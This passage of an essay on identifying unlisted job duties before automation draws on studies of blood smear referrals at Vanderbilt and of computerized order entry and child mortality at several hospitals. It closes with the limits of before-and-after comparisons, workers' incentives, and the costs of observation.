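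Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville has since carried out the kind of audit described in step 7. Its technologists examine blood smears themselves and refer some to a pathologist, a doctor who specializes in diagnosis from tissue and blood. Brown, Simonds and Mosse (2026), in *Improving laboratory criteria to reduce unnecessary peripheral blood smear reviews by pathologists*, went through 1,782 of these referrals. In 89% of them, the pathologist had added nothing to the technologist's reading. Three of the laboratory's rules, for high platelet counts, low platelet counts and low white cell counts, had led to 374 referrals, none of which changed a reading. The laboratory dropped those rules in June 2025. Referrals then fell by 17%, and the share that added something rose from 7% to 16%.

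The audit had no control group, and Brown and colleagues could not count the abnormal samples that never reached a pathologist. Although the 374 referrals turned up nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 125 by the observation formula. The laboratory kept two other rules, for high white cell counts and atypical lymphocytes, because they occasionally led to an important finding even though they rarely changed a reading.

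The most useful entry on Vanderbilt's referral form was "Other", which technologists can tick to write in their own reason for wanting a pathologist to look. It accounted for 15% of referrals but for 51 of the 105 changes that seemed likely to affect a patient's care. When technologists ticked it because they were unsure of the cell type, the pathologist changed the reading 77% of the time. The 51 is approximate because one person made most of the judgments about likely effects on care. But a technologist's doubt was evidently a better reason for a second look than most of the form's rules, and a laboratory that removed the box to standardize its referrals would have lost those second looks.

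### Computerized orders for sick children

Hospitals have also replaced doctors' handwritten prescriptions and test requests with orders entered on a computer, mainly to prevent medication errors. In *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) examine the change at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which switched over within six days in October 2002.

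The study looked at children transferred from other hospitals. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 died, or 2.80%. In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died, or 6.57%. At the earlier rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high under the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

Before the switch, doctors could write orders while a child was still on the way, so treatment was ready on arrival. The new system did not accept orders until the child was in the building. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, add that entering an order took minutes instead of seconds, and that nurses could no longer give drugs from the bedside because the hospital had moved them all to the pharmacy. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) describes further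 delays because a nurse had to activate each order, the computers sometimes seemed to freeze, and the system had no working order sets (ready-made groups of orders for common situations).

A designer could reasonably describe ordering as a doctor prescribing something for a patient in the hospital, which leaves out preparing for a child who is still in an ambulance. The hospital's usual measure didn't reveal the omission either. An earlier study there had found that harm from drugs fell significantly after the switch, so anyone who judged the system by its original purpose would have thought it was working.

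Seattle Children's Hospital introduced the same system in 2003. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) explains that the hospital's leaders first worked with their counterparts in Pittsburgh to find out what had gone wrong. The Seattle hospital built order sets to make ordering faster, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Deaths in its intensive care unit did not change over the following 13 months.

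Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford, which used software from the same company, had even longer to learn from others. Christopher Longhurst, who led its study, said in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010) that staff spent 18 months planning and mapping how the work was done. They also ran the system in parallel with the paper process before it went live in November 2007. The hospital could not register critically ill premature babies on the computer fast enough, so it kept their orders on paper for six months. In *CPOE and Patient Safety* (Healthcare Innovation, 2013), Longhurst adds that the hospital's board tracked 32 measures of the project and included deaths because of what had happened in Pittsburgh. In the 18 months after the system went live, the death rate was 20% lower than before.

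The Stanford hospital switched almost everything else at once, so a gradual rollout cannot explain its better result. Preparation is a more likely explanation. Sutcliffe, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, reviewed 20 studies of computerized prescribing for children. Pittsburgh had prepared for about three months and used an unmodified commercial package, while another hospital in the review had prepared for about two years. None of the three studies that found harmful results described involving staff in the design. But these patterns depend on what each team reported, and a hospital may have consulted its staff without mentioning it.

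### What before-and-after comparisons can show

The studies of computerized ordering differ in their patients as well as their preparation. Hennepin County Medical Center in Minneapolis is a useful comparison because its emergency department also initially refused orders until the patient arrived.

| Hospital | Patients compared | Period after the switch | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1,942 children transferred from elsewhere | 5 months | Rose from 2.80% to 6.57% |
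| Seattle | 2,533 children in intensive care | 13 months | No change |
| Stanford | About 97,500 discharges from the whole hospital | 18 months | Fell by 20% |
| Minneapolis | 5,943 critically ill emergency patients | 12 months | 10.32% before, 10.31% after |

*Implementation of Computerized Physician Order Entry for Critical Patients in an Academic Emergency Department* estimates that the Minneapolis rule delayed computer orders by three to five minutes. But staff kept most drugs in the treatment room, and doctors could give spoken orders for drugs needed immediately to save a life. Losing early orders may have been much more dangerous in Pittsburgh because the drugs had moved to the pharmacy at the same time. After the switch, 64.3% of the Minneapolis patients went straight home, down from 66.8%, which could mean some recovered less well. The department later began registering critical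 patients before they arrived, and staff estimate they can now place about 75% of these patients' orders in advance.

In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) had seven experts comment on the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies. They concluded that the two were "almost non-comparable" rather than contradictory. Children transferred from other hospitals often need treatment within minutes, so a delay would hurt them more than most patients in a hospital-wide study.

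Any comparison between two periods also reflects whatever else changed. In Pittsburgh, the five months after the switch included the winter, although deaths were also higher than in the same months a year earlier. Longhurst said the whole increase came in the first three months and that the hospital later reversed it. Staff may have needed time to learn the system, in which case a study that began in the fourth month would have found no increase.

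The good result at Stanford needs as much caution. *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, 2010) estimates that 36 fewer patients died, but quotes Longhurst as emphasizing that this was a correlation. The hospital had also changed its intensive care staffing and introduced rapid response teams, which rush to patients who are getting worse. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome of critically ill adult patients* reports that the confidence interval for the 20% fall ran from 0.8% to 40%. Its own study, at another hospital, found no significant change in deaths.

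Death rates can also fall without any of these changes. Joffe, Anton and Burkholder (2011), in *Reduction in hospital mortality over time*, found that mortality fell at a hospital that had never introduced the kind of emergency team that other studies had credited with saving lives. If that hospital had started a team halfway through, the team would have looked effective. The Stanford researchers partly allowed for such trends by comparing their hospital's deaths with the number expected from 42 similar hospitals.

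A hospital could get stronger evidence by switching its wards to the new system one at a time, in random order. It could then compare the switched wards with those still using paper over the same months. This method fits well with withdrawing people in stages, and an employer could use it with branches or delivery depots.

### What the procedure still misses

No employer will find every unlisted duty. Some come up too rarely to observe, and others depend on tacit knowledge, only part of which is captured in records such as Amazon drivers' routes. An employer can partly make up for this by copying Vanderbilt's "Other" box, which lets staff pass on a case for a reason nobody listed in advance. Automating the whole role removes that safeguard, unless the agent that replaces the staff can also flag a case for an unlisted reason and somebody has time to look into it.

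Workers also have little reason to reveal their duties to an employer who plans to replace them. An assistant who explains everything may prove that the job is too complicated to automate, or may hand over the instructions for a replacement, so saying nothing can feel safer. Other workers may exaggerate, calling a habit essential when nobody would miss it. The blood count experts were in an easier position because their rules kept a person at the microscope.

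Employers can promise people another job before the interviews begin, but staff who have seen such promises broken will not believe them. In Muller's study, the union recruited the operators, which may have made them more willing to talk. People who have retired or moved to another department have less to lose by being honest, as do the customers and colleagues who receive the work. Withdrawing staff in stages also tests their claims about their duties, since an exaggerated duty can stop without anyone noticing. But it can take a while for anyone to notice that a valuable duty has stopped if it is needed only once in 1,000 cases.

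The full procedure isn't always worth its cost. Suppose an employer handles 10,000 cases a year, each taking an hour, and pays observers 50 an hour. Watching 3,000 cases would cost 150,000. If a duty comes up once in 1,000 cases and is worth 2,000 each time, it adds 20,000 a year, so finding it this way would take seven and a half years to pay off. That employer would do better to spend a few days interviewing experienced staff and then keep one of them on call.
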